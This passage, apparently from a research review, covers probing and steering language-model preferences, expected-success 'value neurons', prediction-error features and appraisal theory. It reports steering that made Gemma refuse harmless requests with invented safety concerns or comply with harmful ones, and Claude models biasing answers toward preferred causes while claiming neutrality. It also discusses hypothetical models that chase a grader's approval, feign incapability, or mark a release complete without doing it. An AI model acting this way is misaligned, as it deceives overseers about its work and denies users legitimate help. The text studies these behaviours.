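Here Φ is the function that converts a distance on the normal distribution into a probability. Suppose for simplicity that the square root is always 1. If a model chooses a short story over a spreadsheet 84% of the time, their utilities differ by 1. If it chooses the spreadsheet over a scam email 93% of the time, their utilities differ by 1.5. The utilities of the story and the scam email should then differ by 2.5, so the model should choose the story over the email more than 99% of the time. If it doesn't, a single set of utilities can't describe its choices.

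Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The utilities fit the choices of larger models better. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone. The probes were more accurate in larger models and later layers, and in the largest models they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This showed that preferences can be decoded from activations, but a probe could be just as accurate by detecting descriptive features that correlate with preference.

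### Training the preference vector

Gilg and colleagues replaced outcomes with tasks that the model would actually carry out. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests.
2. They showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it.
3. They fitted a utility to each task from these choices.
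4. They gave the model each task by itself and saved its activations at the end of the prompt.
5. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities, used another 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights, and kept 1,000 for testing.

The probe's weights form the preference vector. The activations in step 4 come from one task at a time, so the probe can't succeed by detecting which of two tasks the model has already chosen.

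The correlations between predicted and measured utilities were high, even when the researchers left one of 14 topics out of training and tested the probe on it:

| Model | New tasks, familiar topics | Tasks on a topic left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

Both probes beat a text-encoder baseline, by a wider margin on unfamiliar topics. This strong baseline was a linear probe trained to predict the same utilities from the output of an existing encoder with about eight billion parameters. Task content therefore predicts a good deal of the preference, but the models' own activations predict more.

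### Changing what the model prefers

In the second test, the researchers kept the tasks fixed and changed the prompt. After instructions such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated closely with changes in how often the model chose them (r ≈ 0.95). The correlation was still high (r = 0.86) when the subject and the type of task had opposite effects on the model's preference, as with a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told that it hates cheese.

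Another test used ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which made the character either like or dislike something. The probe had to identify which of 50 tasks that sentence affected most. It ranked the right task first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The researchers also tested a persona named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They took 500 harmful requests and rewrote each as a harmless one on the same topic. They then supplied a response that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of the response. When Gemma was the default assistant, its average score was 4.52 points lower for the harmful requests than for the harmless ones. When it was Damien Kross, the average was 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't change sign, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily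 explain the reversal.

This reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. The gap narrowed without changing sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. The text encoder can also reverse its scores. It usually scores true statements above false ones, but it did the opposite when the prompt told the model to lie.

### Why steering became so much stronger

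To steer Gemma's choice between two tasks, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As the amount added to a task's activations went from −6% to +6% of the activations' average length, the probability that Gemma chose that task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

An earlier forum report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that a push of 3% had an effect of only about 17 percentage points. That experiment used 300 pairs of tasks for which Gemma had no firm preference. Such pairs should be the easiest to influence, so using different tasks probably doesn't explain why steering later became stronger.

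The more important change was probably the layer. The report used the direction from layer 31 of 62, where the probe predicted utilities best. For the paper, the researchers tried steering at 20 layers and found that it worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, and best at layer 23. They also ran Gemma on the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the prompt from one run to the other. Copying a single layer's activations did almost nothing up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and stopped working at layer 35. This suggests that by layer 31 the activations at the end of the prompt may already encode the choice, so changing how the model represents the tasks would come too late to affect it.

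The push was also larger. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the range from 0.01 to 0.99 is exploratory.

Steering failed on Qwen, so that model has not passed the third test. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering at comparable strengths moved the probability of a choice by at most 0.06, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Steering up to 40 times stronger moved it by no more than 0.17. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer with a single direction.

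Even in Gemma, the vector is only one of the things that can determine a choice. When the researchers removed it from the activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. This comparison is hard to interpret, because a single random direction in a 5,376-dimensional space would normally carry little information.

### Transfer across seven personas

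The researchers next asked whether different personas use the same representation. They compared the default assistant with six prompted characters: an AI named Aura who believes it has experiences, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Damien Kross. They measured each persona's utilities separately.

A probe trained on the assistant might predict another character's preferences just because the two like similar things, so its accuracy should be compared with how similar their utilities are. The assistant's and Damien Kross's utilities correlated at −0.146, yet the assistant's probe, applied to Kross's activations, predicted his utilities with a correlation of +0.243. In all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, the probe did better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest. Steering with the assistant's vector also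 worked on the six other characters, moving their average probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95.

This is good evidence of some sharing, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Damien Kross's utilities. In the earlier report, which used different tasks and a slightly different layer and token, the correlation was −0.16. Transfer to this persona, the one least like the assistant, therefore seems to depend on details of the method.

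Probes also transfer unevenly to personas that researchers create by further training rather than by prompting. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat the similarity baseline for all 11 trained characters, including one that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 at predicting the assistant's, although each worked well on its own persona. A goal acquired in training could likewise change how a model represents its preferences, so that a probe trained on the ordinary assistant doesn't detect them.

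### Compliance with the prompt

The vector doesn't seem to represent how well a task complies with the persona prompt. If it did, a positive push should make Damien Kross choose the harmful task regardless of which task the researchers steer, but he chose the harmless task when they pushed that one. The researchers also trained the probe without persona prompts, and steering still worked when they moved the prompt to an earlier message.

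These results are strong evidence against simple compliance with a persona. A broader signal meaning "this is the task to do" is harder to rule out. Song and colleagues found a similar signal in vision-language models, where it marked the shapes that belonged to the answer. If steering adds such a signal to a task, the model might choose the task without evaluating it as good.

Steering during open-ended conversation gives some reason to think the vector is more than a signal for doing what the user asks. Strong negative steering made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Strong positive steering sometimes made it turn down work as beneath it, but also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. A signal for compliance wouldn't cause refusals in both directions. However, the evidence that Gemma turned down work as beneath it is anecdotal, and a signal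 for willingness could equally explain the rise in harmful compliance.

### A general sense of good or correct

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, even though it was not trained on such statements. The average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. The vector may therefore encode a general sense that something is good or correct, with liking a task as one example.

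Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found such a direction in another model, Qwen2.5-14B. They asked it to support or oppose 175 statements on topics such as abortion and identified the direction along which its activations varied most. They also found a direction for factual truth, using statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. The readings along the two directions correlated at 0.995. Pushing the activations along the first direction also changed the model's factual answers and the reasoning it gave for them. For example, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" to justify placing "ice" before "house".

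In most of these tasks, the model had to accept or reject something, so the direction may represent its readiness to agree. Emotion vectors also correlate with models' preferences and are similarly hard to interpret.

Gilg and colleagues' vector could represent whatever is right for the current character to say or do. It can't represent truth independently of the character, because false statements scored higher on it when Gemma played a compulsive liar. This interpretation would explain the results on truth, cheese and cruelty together. Task choices can't easily separate it from goal congruence, because when a character who likes cruelty chooses cruel tasks, it is both choosing what it likes and playing its part correctly.

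An accurate but unwelcome report would distinguish a signal for goal congruence from one for correctness. If an assistant has to release a program and correctly reports that the server has failed, the correctness signal should be high and the goal congruence signal should be low.

### Description in a model without preferences

Before developers train a language model to act as an assistant, the base model only predicts text, and there is less reason to think it has preferences about tasks. But the earlier report found that a probe on the base version of Gemma predicted the assistant's utilities on unfamiliar topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the assistant version and 0.35 for one on a small text encoder.

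The report offers two explanations. The base model may already represent the values of the character it is writing about, and training may reuse those representations for the assistant. Or the base model may have sophisticated descriptive features that happen to correlate with value, just as "this leads to food" correlates with what a hungry animal wants, and training could later turn these features into evaluations.

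The experiments with changed prompts rule out simple features such as the topic of a task. They don't rule out a feature such as "this matches what the character is said to like", because the researchers had to change the context to change the preference. The steering results are stronger evidence that Gemma's vector is evaluative. A feature that both describes how well a task suits the character and controls whether the model chooses it does much of what an evaluation is supposed to do. There is no comparable evidence for the base model or Qwen.

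### What a ranking reveals about a goal

A model's utilities for different tasks reveal a lot about what it seeks and avoids. The slacker's favourite tasks, for example, included deciding whether sharks are mammals, and an observer might guess from its preferences that it wants to avoid effort. But different goals can produce similar rankings. Of all the pairs of personas, the mathematician and the strategist had the most similar utilities, with a correlation of 0.51, although one wants proofs and the other wants power. Both like difficult technical problems and dislike friendly, everyday writing. To distinguish them, a researcher would need tasks on which their goals conflict, such as proving a theorem that helps a rival.

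A state may also have a high utility because of what it leads to, since rankings mix final and instrumental goals. Mazeika and colleagues tested 20 small scenarios in which one state made another more likely, such as working hard and getting a promotion. The larger the model, the better its utilities fitted the idea that the first state gets its value from the second. The fit was much worse when the researchers stated unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

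Choices also can't establish a zero point, because they depend only on differences between utilities. The preference vector can therefore show that a model prefers one task to another, but not whether either is good or bad for its goal, as goal congruence requires. An agent can prefer one setback to another even though both are bad for its goal.

Liking a task may also be closer to intrinsic pleasantness than to congruence, since a model may favour mathematics whatever its goal. Gilg and colleagues changed which tasks the model liked, but they didn't give it a goal that made an otherwise unattractive task useful. A researcher could test this by telling the model that it must complete a spreadsheet before it can write a story, a task it prefers. If the vector represents congruence, the spreadsheet task should then score higher on it.

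A single utility for each task may average over several sets of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Random variation around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies in the models' choices, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

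The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 3 12B needed about two for the car dilemmas and one for the jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for city populations. That question has a correct answer, so different rankings don't necessarily represent different values. Still, averaging could mislead a researcher. If a model prefers quick tasks half the time and demanding ones the other half, both might receive middling utilities, and the model would appear to have no preference between them.

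### Preferences without motivation

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models make an effort to get the outcomes they choose, as people usually do when they want something. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

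Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome in 51.2% of cases, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also didn't ignore the stakes entirely, since work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated cause. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, but that would not explain why harmful causes made a difference.

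Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that the effect of preferences depends on the kind of behaviour. When advising users where to donate, their five models strongly favoured the organisations they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about less preferred organisations. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an organisation, two models were slightly more accurate for organisations they preferred, one tended in the opposite direction, and two showed no relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools.

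Preferences can also influence answers when they shouldn't. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and told them that the answer would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. Many models adjusted their estimates in favour of the good cause, and Claude models often did so while insisting their answers were unbiased. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue these values in every context.

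Preferences fairly consistently influence a model's advice and judgements, which are a kind of choice, but only occasionally influence its effort. Someone who infers a goal from the preference vector therefore can't assume that the model will work harder for that goal or persist through obstacles.

### Looking for a goal beneath the personas

Some researchers picture a model's personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent, sometimes called the Shoggoth after a monster in horror fiction. If that agent had preferences, they might influence the readings whichever persona the model adopted. Such a persona-independent attractor would be a natural place to look for a lasting goal.

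Gilg and colleagues tested whether their probes' errors leaned toward the assistant's preferences. They trained a probe on one character, applied it to another, and statistically removed the second character's actual utilities from the predictions. The remainder correlated at 0.67 with the training character's utilities, but only at 0.29 with the assistant's. After they also removed the training character's utilities, what was left resembled the assistant's preferences about as much as Aura's and the strategist's, and slightly less than the mathematician's.

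These results could still partly reflect a general sense of which tasks are good, although the researchers argue that they rule this out too. If all the characters except Damien Kross shared such a sense, the leftover predictions would resemble several of them about equally and would not resemble his, which is what the researchers found. But the probes clearly also learned something specific to the character they were trained on.

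The lack of an attractor makes a lasting goal harder to find, because readings from the assistant persona mainly show what the assistant prefers. A researcher can't assume that these are the model's underlying preferences, or find the underlying ones by subtracting the persona's influence. Training a probe on more personas improves its predictions for new characters (the average correlation rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four) because the probe follows each character's preferences more closely. This doesn't isolate a lasting goal, which would stay the same across characters.

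The search could also have missed a lasting goal, because it could detect only a pull towards one of the seven sets of preferences that the researchers had measured. An underlying agent might share none of them. For example, a model that seeks the approval of whoever checks its work might have no reason to prefer a story to a mathematics problem. Its goal would be more likely to appear in choices between two tasks that are identical except that somebody will check only one of them. To count as lasting, that preference would have to persist when the model plays the slacker, the contrarian and Damien Kross.

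## Goal congruence during a task: expected success and prediction error

The preference vector predicts which task a model would choose, but goal congruence can also change while the model is working. Suppose an assistant has to fix a fault and release a program by noon. Its expected success, the probability that it will finish the task, might change as follows.

| Event | Expected success | Change |
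|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts work | 0.5 | |
| It finds the faulty line | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| The publishing server breaks down | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Somebody repairs the server | 0.7 | +0.4 |

The level of expected success shows how well the task is going, and a change in that level shows whether the latest event helped or hindered it. The change is a prediction error, which some computational models equate with goal congruence. Researchers have looked for both quantities in language models, mostly while the models solve mathematics problems.

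### A probe for expected success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to estimate, at each point in a solution, whether the model would reach the right answer. The probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, takes the activations at one layer of the language model and outputs a number, V(s), where s is the text so far. The only training label is the final reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

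The probe's error at each step t is

δ = γV(s′) − V(s) before the end, and δ = r − V(s) at the end

where s′ is the text after the next step and γ is the discount factor, which they set at 0.99999. Training minimises the sum of δ² over many solutions. For example, suppose the probe's readings during a solution are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and the answer is wrong. Ignoring the discount, the sum is (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.29. To reduce it, the probe has to give readings that agree from one step to the next and end close to the actual outcome. Nobody has to label individual steps as good or bad.

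Xu and colleagues then tested how much of the activation vector the probe needed. They ranked the vector's individual numbers, which they call neurons, by the size of the probe's weights on them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones without retraining the probe. They measured the probe's accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher reading to a problem the model goes on to solve than to one it fails, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

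The AUC stayed roughly level, and sometimes rose, even after Xu and colleagues removed 99% of the neurons, which left about 50 of 5,120 in the largest model. They call the remaining neurons value neurons. The result held for mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction-following, and for models from several developers. Many of the same value neurons appeared in both a base model and versions of it trained further by reinforcement learning. At the 99% level, the overlap was 0.28 on a scale where identical sets score 1, compared with 0.005 for random sets.

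Pruning shows that a few neurons are enough to predict success, but the other 99% may contain the same information. Training a new probe on only those neurons would show whether they do. The main pruning tests use activations from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so they measure a forecast of its ability and not its progress. When probes used the last token of the finished solution instead, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 in four models. However, those activations reflect the whole solution, so a probe might respond to signs of trouble in it, such as repeated corrections.

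One experiment bears on how much the forecast adds to what anyone could see from the question. The researchers trained a value probe on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and applied it to GSM8K, an easier set, using the model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Predictor of a correct answer | AUC |
|---|---|
| Value probe | 0.692 |
| Length of the question | 0.661 |
| An existing probe for correctness | 0.641 |
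| The model's stated confidence | 0.640 |
| Probability of the model's first token | 0.570 |

The value probe did best, and it was tested on unfamiliar problems. But it did only 0.031 better than question length, which is not an evaluation.

Other work has tracked success during a task. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) projected solutions to competition problems onto a direction a probe had learned. Readings for successful solutions generally stayed higher and steadier, while those for failed solutions fluctuated and drifted down, especially in the middle and later stages. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained linear probes to separate success from failure at each step of an agent's task.

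### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model's performance depends on these neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time and running the model on MATH500. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, normally solves 75.2% of the problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without 1% of neurons, chosen by the probe | Accuracy without 1% of neurons, chosen at random |
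|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Random neurons are a weak comparison, because other researchers have found small sets of neurons and weights that have unusually strong effects on language models. The revised paper therefore adds four such sets as controls in layer 2. Removing any one of these sets lowered accuracy by at most 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons.

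The damage also depended on the kind of question. Removing the layer-2 value neurons lowered the score by 38.2 points on MATH500 and 40.2 on GSM8K, but only 16.0 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions that rely more on recalling facts. Guessing explains part of the difference, because it would score about 25% on ARC. After subtracting that 25%, the model lost 28% of its ARC score, compared with about half of its MATH500 score. The neurons therefore seem to matter more for reasoning than for recall.

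General damage to the model could produce the same pattern, though. If removing the neurons added a 2% chance of error at each step, the model would get an extra 2% of one-step answers wrong but about a third of 20-step solutions.

Without the layer-5 neurons, the model solved almost nothing. This collapse seems too large to come only from losing information about expected success, since a student who lost all sense of how an exam was going could still do arithmetic. The neurons probably also carry other information that the model needs to calculate. If so, the experiment shows that the model needs these neurons, but not that it uses their information about expected success.

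Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary. They leave two possible confounds to future work: the probe's stability across different solutions and the large size of some activations. They have not tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks where rewards are hard to define, such as open-ended writing. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that they say improved their understanding of the results.

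### Steering expected success

A gentler intervention would raise or lower the model's expectation of success without impairing its ability to calculate. Researchers could then check whether the model persists or reconsiders. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) did something close to this with Qwen3-8B in *The Value Axis*.

The researchers built their direction from 300 written conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule, such as that a paragraph has to include a dash. The user asks the assistant to modify a paragraph, then answers +1 or −1. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, each new paragraph satisfies it at a particular point. They averaged Qwen's activations after that point and subtracted the average before it. The resulting direction distinguished "before" from "after" for 25 rules they had left out, with an AUC above 0.95 at the best layers.

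The direction also worked outside the game. On competition mathematics, the reading along it was higher when Qwen was going to say that its answer was correct, and dropped just before Qwen changed course with a word such as "Wait". Steering towards high value made Qwen backtrack less and say more often that a partial solution would succeed. Steering towards low value did the opposite. When the researchers asked instead whether the solution was incorrect, the effects on the answer reversed, so the direction doesn't simply make the model say yes.

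We would expect these effects if expected success helps a model decide whether to continue. But the reading isn't a pure measure of success, and may partly track whether code looks normal. Jiang and colleagues also compared working programs with altered copies, and the working version usually scored higher. Replacing the variable names with single letters, which makes a program harder to read but doesn't stop it working, lowered the reading more reliably than adding real bugs did.

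Expected success also differs from desirability. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. When the assistant produced the preferred word, that word had the highest reading of the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. The reading didn't rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's list, and steering a listed word towards high value didn't make the model choose it more often. By contrast, steering with Gilg and colleagues' preference vector changed which task Gemma chose. A model can evidently represent "this is going well" separately from "this is the option I prefer", so someone inferring a goal needs to know which of them a probe has found.

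### Signals that resemble prediction errors

Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track changes in expected success. They call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In their original version, they selected neurons whose activity dipped when a promising solution failed and rose when an unpromising one succeeded. Their main example, neuron 1517 in layer 5, peaked when the model reached a key conclusion and fell when it made a mistake. This evidence is suggestive, but it consists mainly of individual cases, and they had selected the neurons for showing this pattern.

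The revised version adds a quantitative test based on repeated rollouts, in which the model completes the same partial solution several times. If four out of ten completions are correct when they start before a paragraph and nine out of ten are correct when they start after it, the paragraph has a prediction error of +0.5. A second probe learns to predict these errors from each paragraph's average activations.

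The probe's predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.281 with the errors, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. This average covers all layers of the model, so some layers probably did better. But it includes only errors larger than 0.3, which should be the easiest to detect, and this cut-off gave the best result of the four tested. With a cut-off of 0.1, the correlation was 0.152. An observer couldn't rely on such a probe to tell whether a particular step had helped.

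Even so, a weak signal can help in choosing between many possible steps. Using a probe trained on MATH500 to guide Llama-3.1-8B's search for solutions to GSM8K problems raised accuracy from 90.7% to 94.4%, compared with 92.8% for an existing method of scoring steps.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for prediction errors in language models earlier, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it went left or right twice per round, and only the second move could earn a reward. An algorithm that learns from prediction errors, including errors about later rewards, described the model's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards.

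The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set. The feature most correlated with the algorithm's prediction errors had a correlation of 0.58, and its activation jumped when the rewards or the effects of moves changed unexpectedly. They had picked it from many features across 80 layers, so chance may have inflated the correlation. But when they set it to zero, the model played significantly worse and its choices looked less like the algorithm's. Setting the least correlated feature from the same layer to zero didn't make the model's choices look less like the algorithm's.

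Two further experiments show why a prediction error isn't necessarily an appraisal. In one, Llama read the moves of a separate agent crossing a grid and predicted its next move. Several features correlated at 0.75 or more with that agent's prediction errors, although the rewards were the agent's, not Llama's. In the other, Llama read a random walk through a network of named points, with no rewards at all. One feature correlated at 0.60 with errors in predicting which points the walk would visit later, compared with at most 0.18 for surprise at the next point. Removing the feature most closely related to these errors reduced Llama's accuracy in predicting the next point from 24.3% to 18.9%.

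The same kind of calculation can therefore track rewards, another agent's rewards, or facts that are neither good nor bad for anyone. A signal that resembles a prediction error is evidence of goal congruence only if researchers can show that it concerns something the model is trying to achieve. Demircan and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for each task, so their results don't identify a single feature that works across tasks.

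### Tracking success without seeking it

A language model can track correctness without seeking it, just as a sports commentator can follow each team's chances without wanting either to win. A probe trained on correctness, like the coin probe in the earlier example, can't show whether the model also seeks it.

Models with quite different goals would need the information that Xu and colleagues' probe detects. A model whose goal was its user's approval would have to track whether its answers were correct, since users usually approve of correct answers, and a model whose goal was to seem incapable would have to track the same thing to fail convincingly.

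Interpreting a more general direction can also involve an assumption about the model's goal. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in an artificial maze whose contents were designed to have no emotional associations. They found directions for rewarded and punished paths. Steering with the punishment direction made models uncertain, prone to backtrack and more likely to refuse requests, even if they had never trained in the maze. Han and colleagues interpret what they found as a representation of how well the model is doing relative to its goals, which they call functional welfare. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that a model failing its assigned task has low functional welfare in this sense only if completing the task is its goal.

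The word-preference experiment comes somewhat closer to detecting a goal that the prompt doesn't mention. When Jiang and colleagues told the trained models to use their preferred word in variable and function names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. The word was useless for the programming task, so its effect must have come from the earlier training. But this only shows that training can raise confidence after a rewarded behaviour. A model that seeks opportunities to use the word would be better evidence of a goal.

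### When correctness and approval come apart

A useful experiment would make correctness conflict with another candidate goal, and read the result with a probe trained on neither. For example, a model could submit answers to an automatic grader whose answer key contains some mistakes. The model can work out the true answers, and after each submission it learns the grader's verdict. There are four possible outcomes:

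| Outcome | Reading if the goal is correctness | Reading if the goal is approval |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | high | high |
| Right answer, rejected | high | low |
| Wrong answer, accepted | low | high |
| Wrong answer, rejected | low | low |

In ordinary tests, almost every case belongs to the top or bottom row, where the two goals predict the same reading. Their predictions differ in the middle rows. Suppose the readings from top to bottom are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Right answers average 0.55 and wrong answers 0.35, a difference of 0.2. Accepted answers average 0.7 and rejected ones 0.2, a difference of 0.5. The signal would then depend more on approval than on correctness.

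The choice of probe matters. Xu and colleagues trained their probe on correctness, so it would favour correctness as the explanation. In Jiang and colleagues' game, satisfying the rule and pleasing the user always went together, so their direction could reflect either. Han and colleagues' maze direction is a better candidate, because reward in the maze depended on neither correct answers nor a person's approval. A probe trained on setbacks to many unrelated goals would also be suitable.

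Words like "accepted" are pleasant in themselves and could mislead researchers, so the grader should use arbitrary signals, such as blue and green, and swap their meanings halfway through. A rejection that the model expects produces no prediction error, so researchers should either measure the level of expected success or tell the model about the mistake in the key only when it receives the verdict.

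A signal that differs between right and wrong answers could track truth in general rather than success at the task. To check this, researchers could ask the model to write plausible wrong options for a multiple-choice exam. Writing a plausible false statement is then a success, so a signal for success should rise when the model does it, while a signal for truth should fall.

To separate a lasting goal from a stated one, the researchers should describe the grader without saying whether its verdict matters, then repeat the experiment with instructions that favour correctness and with different characters. They should also let the model choose which answer to submit when it knows the answer key is wrong. If the probe's readings favour approval but the model keeps submitting the true answer, the probe has not found the evaluation that guides the model's choice.

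## Coping potential: does the model represent what it can do?

Expected success can rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. In the earlier example, it rose when the assistant found the faulty line in the program, and again when somebody else repaired the server. Coping potential concerns the assistant's own abilities, which produced only the first rise.

### Success, difficulty, control and adjustment

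Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- Chance of success is the probability that the agent gets what it wants, for whatever reason.
- Difficulty is how much skill or effort a task demands, which depends on who attempts it.
- Control is how much the agent's own choice of action affects the outcome. In this sense it includes what Scherer calls power.
- Adjustment is how well the agent could live with failure.

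The alternative to the power formula suggested earlier, subtracting the value of doing nothing from the value of the best action, also works with chances of success in place of values. If a lottery ticket has already won and the organisers pay automatically, the winner's chance of getting the money is 1 whatever they do, so their control is 1 − 1 = 0. A mathematician might have a 0.4 chance of completing a hard proof with the most promising of several approaches and no chance without trying, so their control is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.

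| Situation | Chance of success | Difficulty | Control | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery ticket that has already won | certain | none | none | not needed |
| A hard proof with several promising approaches and no deadline | moderate | high | high | easy |
| A simple repair to a file the agent may not change, an hour before a release | low | low | none | hard |
| A coin toss for a penny | moderate | none | none | easy |

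Studies of language models often use one of these to measure another. For example, *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates how difficult a model finds a question from the expected quality of its answer, but expected quality is closer to the model's chance of success.

### How controllability guides coping

In appraisal theory, coping is what a person does about an appraisal. Gratch and Marsella (2004), in *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, built coping into an earlier version of EMA. Their example is a doctor named Tom, whose eleven-year-old patient has inoperable cancer and is in severe pain. Morphine would relieve the pain, but Tom believes it would hasten the boy's death, which has a utility of −100 for Tom.

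EMA sets controllability to the success probability of the known action most likely to restore a threatened goal or undo a bad outcome. If two actions have chances of 0.3 and 0.6, controllability is 0.6. Rules of thumb based on controllability and changeability (the chance that the situation will change without the agent's help) then determine which coping strategy the agent tries first. Gratch and Marsella cite evidence that people tend to make plans when an undesirable event seems controllable, and turn to escapism or resignation when it doesn't.

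Each strategy changes something that the appraisal depends on:

| Strategy | What changes | Tom's version |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | the agent's intentions to act | he decides not to give morphine |
| Denial | the probability of the bad outcome | he tells himself that morphine is harmless |
| Positive reinterpretation | the utility of a good consequence | he gives more weight to relieving pain |
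| Acceptance | the intention, but not the utility | he stops trying to prevent an early death, but still thinks it bad |
| Mental disengagement | the utility of what is at stake | he cares less about the whole matter |

The changes to beliefs and utilities are small at each step, and EMA reverses them if new evidence contradicts them.

Acceptance and mental disengagement can look the same from outside because the agent stops trying in both cases, but its appraisals should differ. An agent that has accepted an outcome finds it as undesirable as before but thinks about it less often, whereas disengagement weakens the appraisal by weakening the goal. A researcher who took readings only after an agent had given up might therefore correctly infer what it wants now but be wrong about what it wanted when it started. Denial is also misleading, because it weakens the reaction without changing the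 goal. A language model need not use any of these strategies, but readings from before and after a setback would help to detect them if it does.

### What an agent does when its route is blocked

An agent's response to an obstacle is evidence about its goal, because different goals make different substitutes acceptable. Suppose the publishing server breaks down while an assistant is releasing a program. The assistant knows it could use a second server, email the program to customers, or mark the release as complete without publishing anything.

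| Response | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It keeps trying the broken server | it expects the fault to pass, or is following a habit |
| It uses the second server | it wants the program published |
| It emails the program to customers | it wants customers to have the program |
| It marks the release as complete | it wants to appear to have finished |
| It gives up | it doesn't want the release enough to use the other routes, or another goal rules them out |

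Before the breakdown, an assistant with any of these goals might have sent the program to the same server.

Giving up is evidence about an agent's goals only if the agent thought it had an alternative, so a researcher has to know which options it thought it had. Suppose an assistant that wants the release would use a known second server 90% of the time, and an indifferent one would use it 20% of the time. Giving up is then eight times as likely from the indifferent assistant (0.8 against 0.1). If neither assistant knows of an alternative, both will give up and the researcher learns nothing about which one wants the release. An assistant may also give up because it wants to follow its instructions, which don't permit using the second server.

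### Predicting success from the question alone

Researchers have mostly probed for the model's chance of success instead. In the simplest design, they give a model a question, save its activations before it writes anything, and train a probe to predict whether its answer will be correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested this kind of probe on older proprietary models in 2022.

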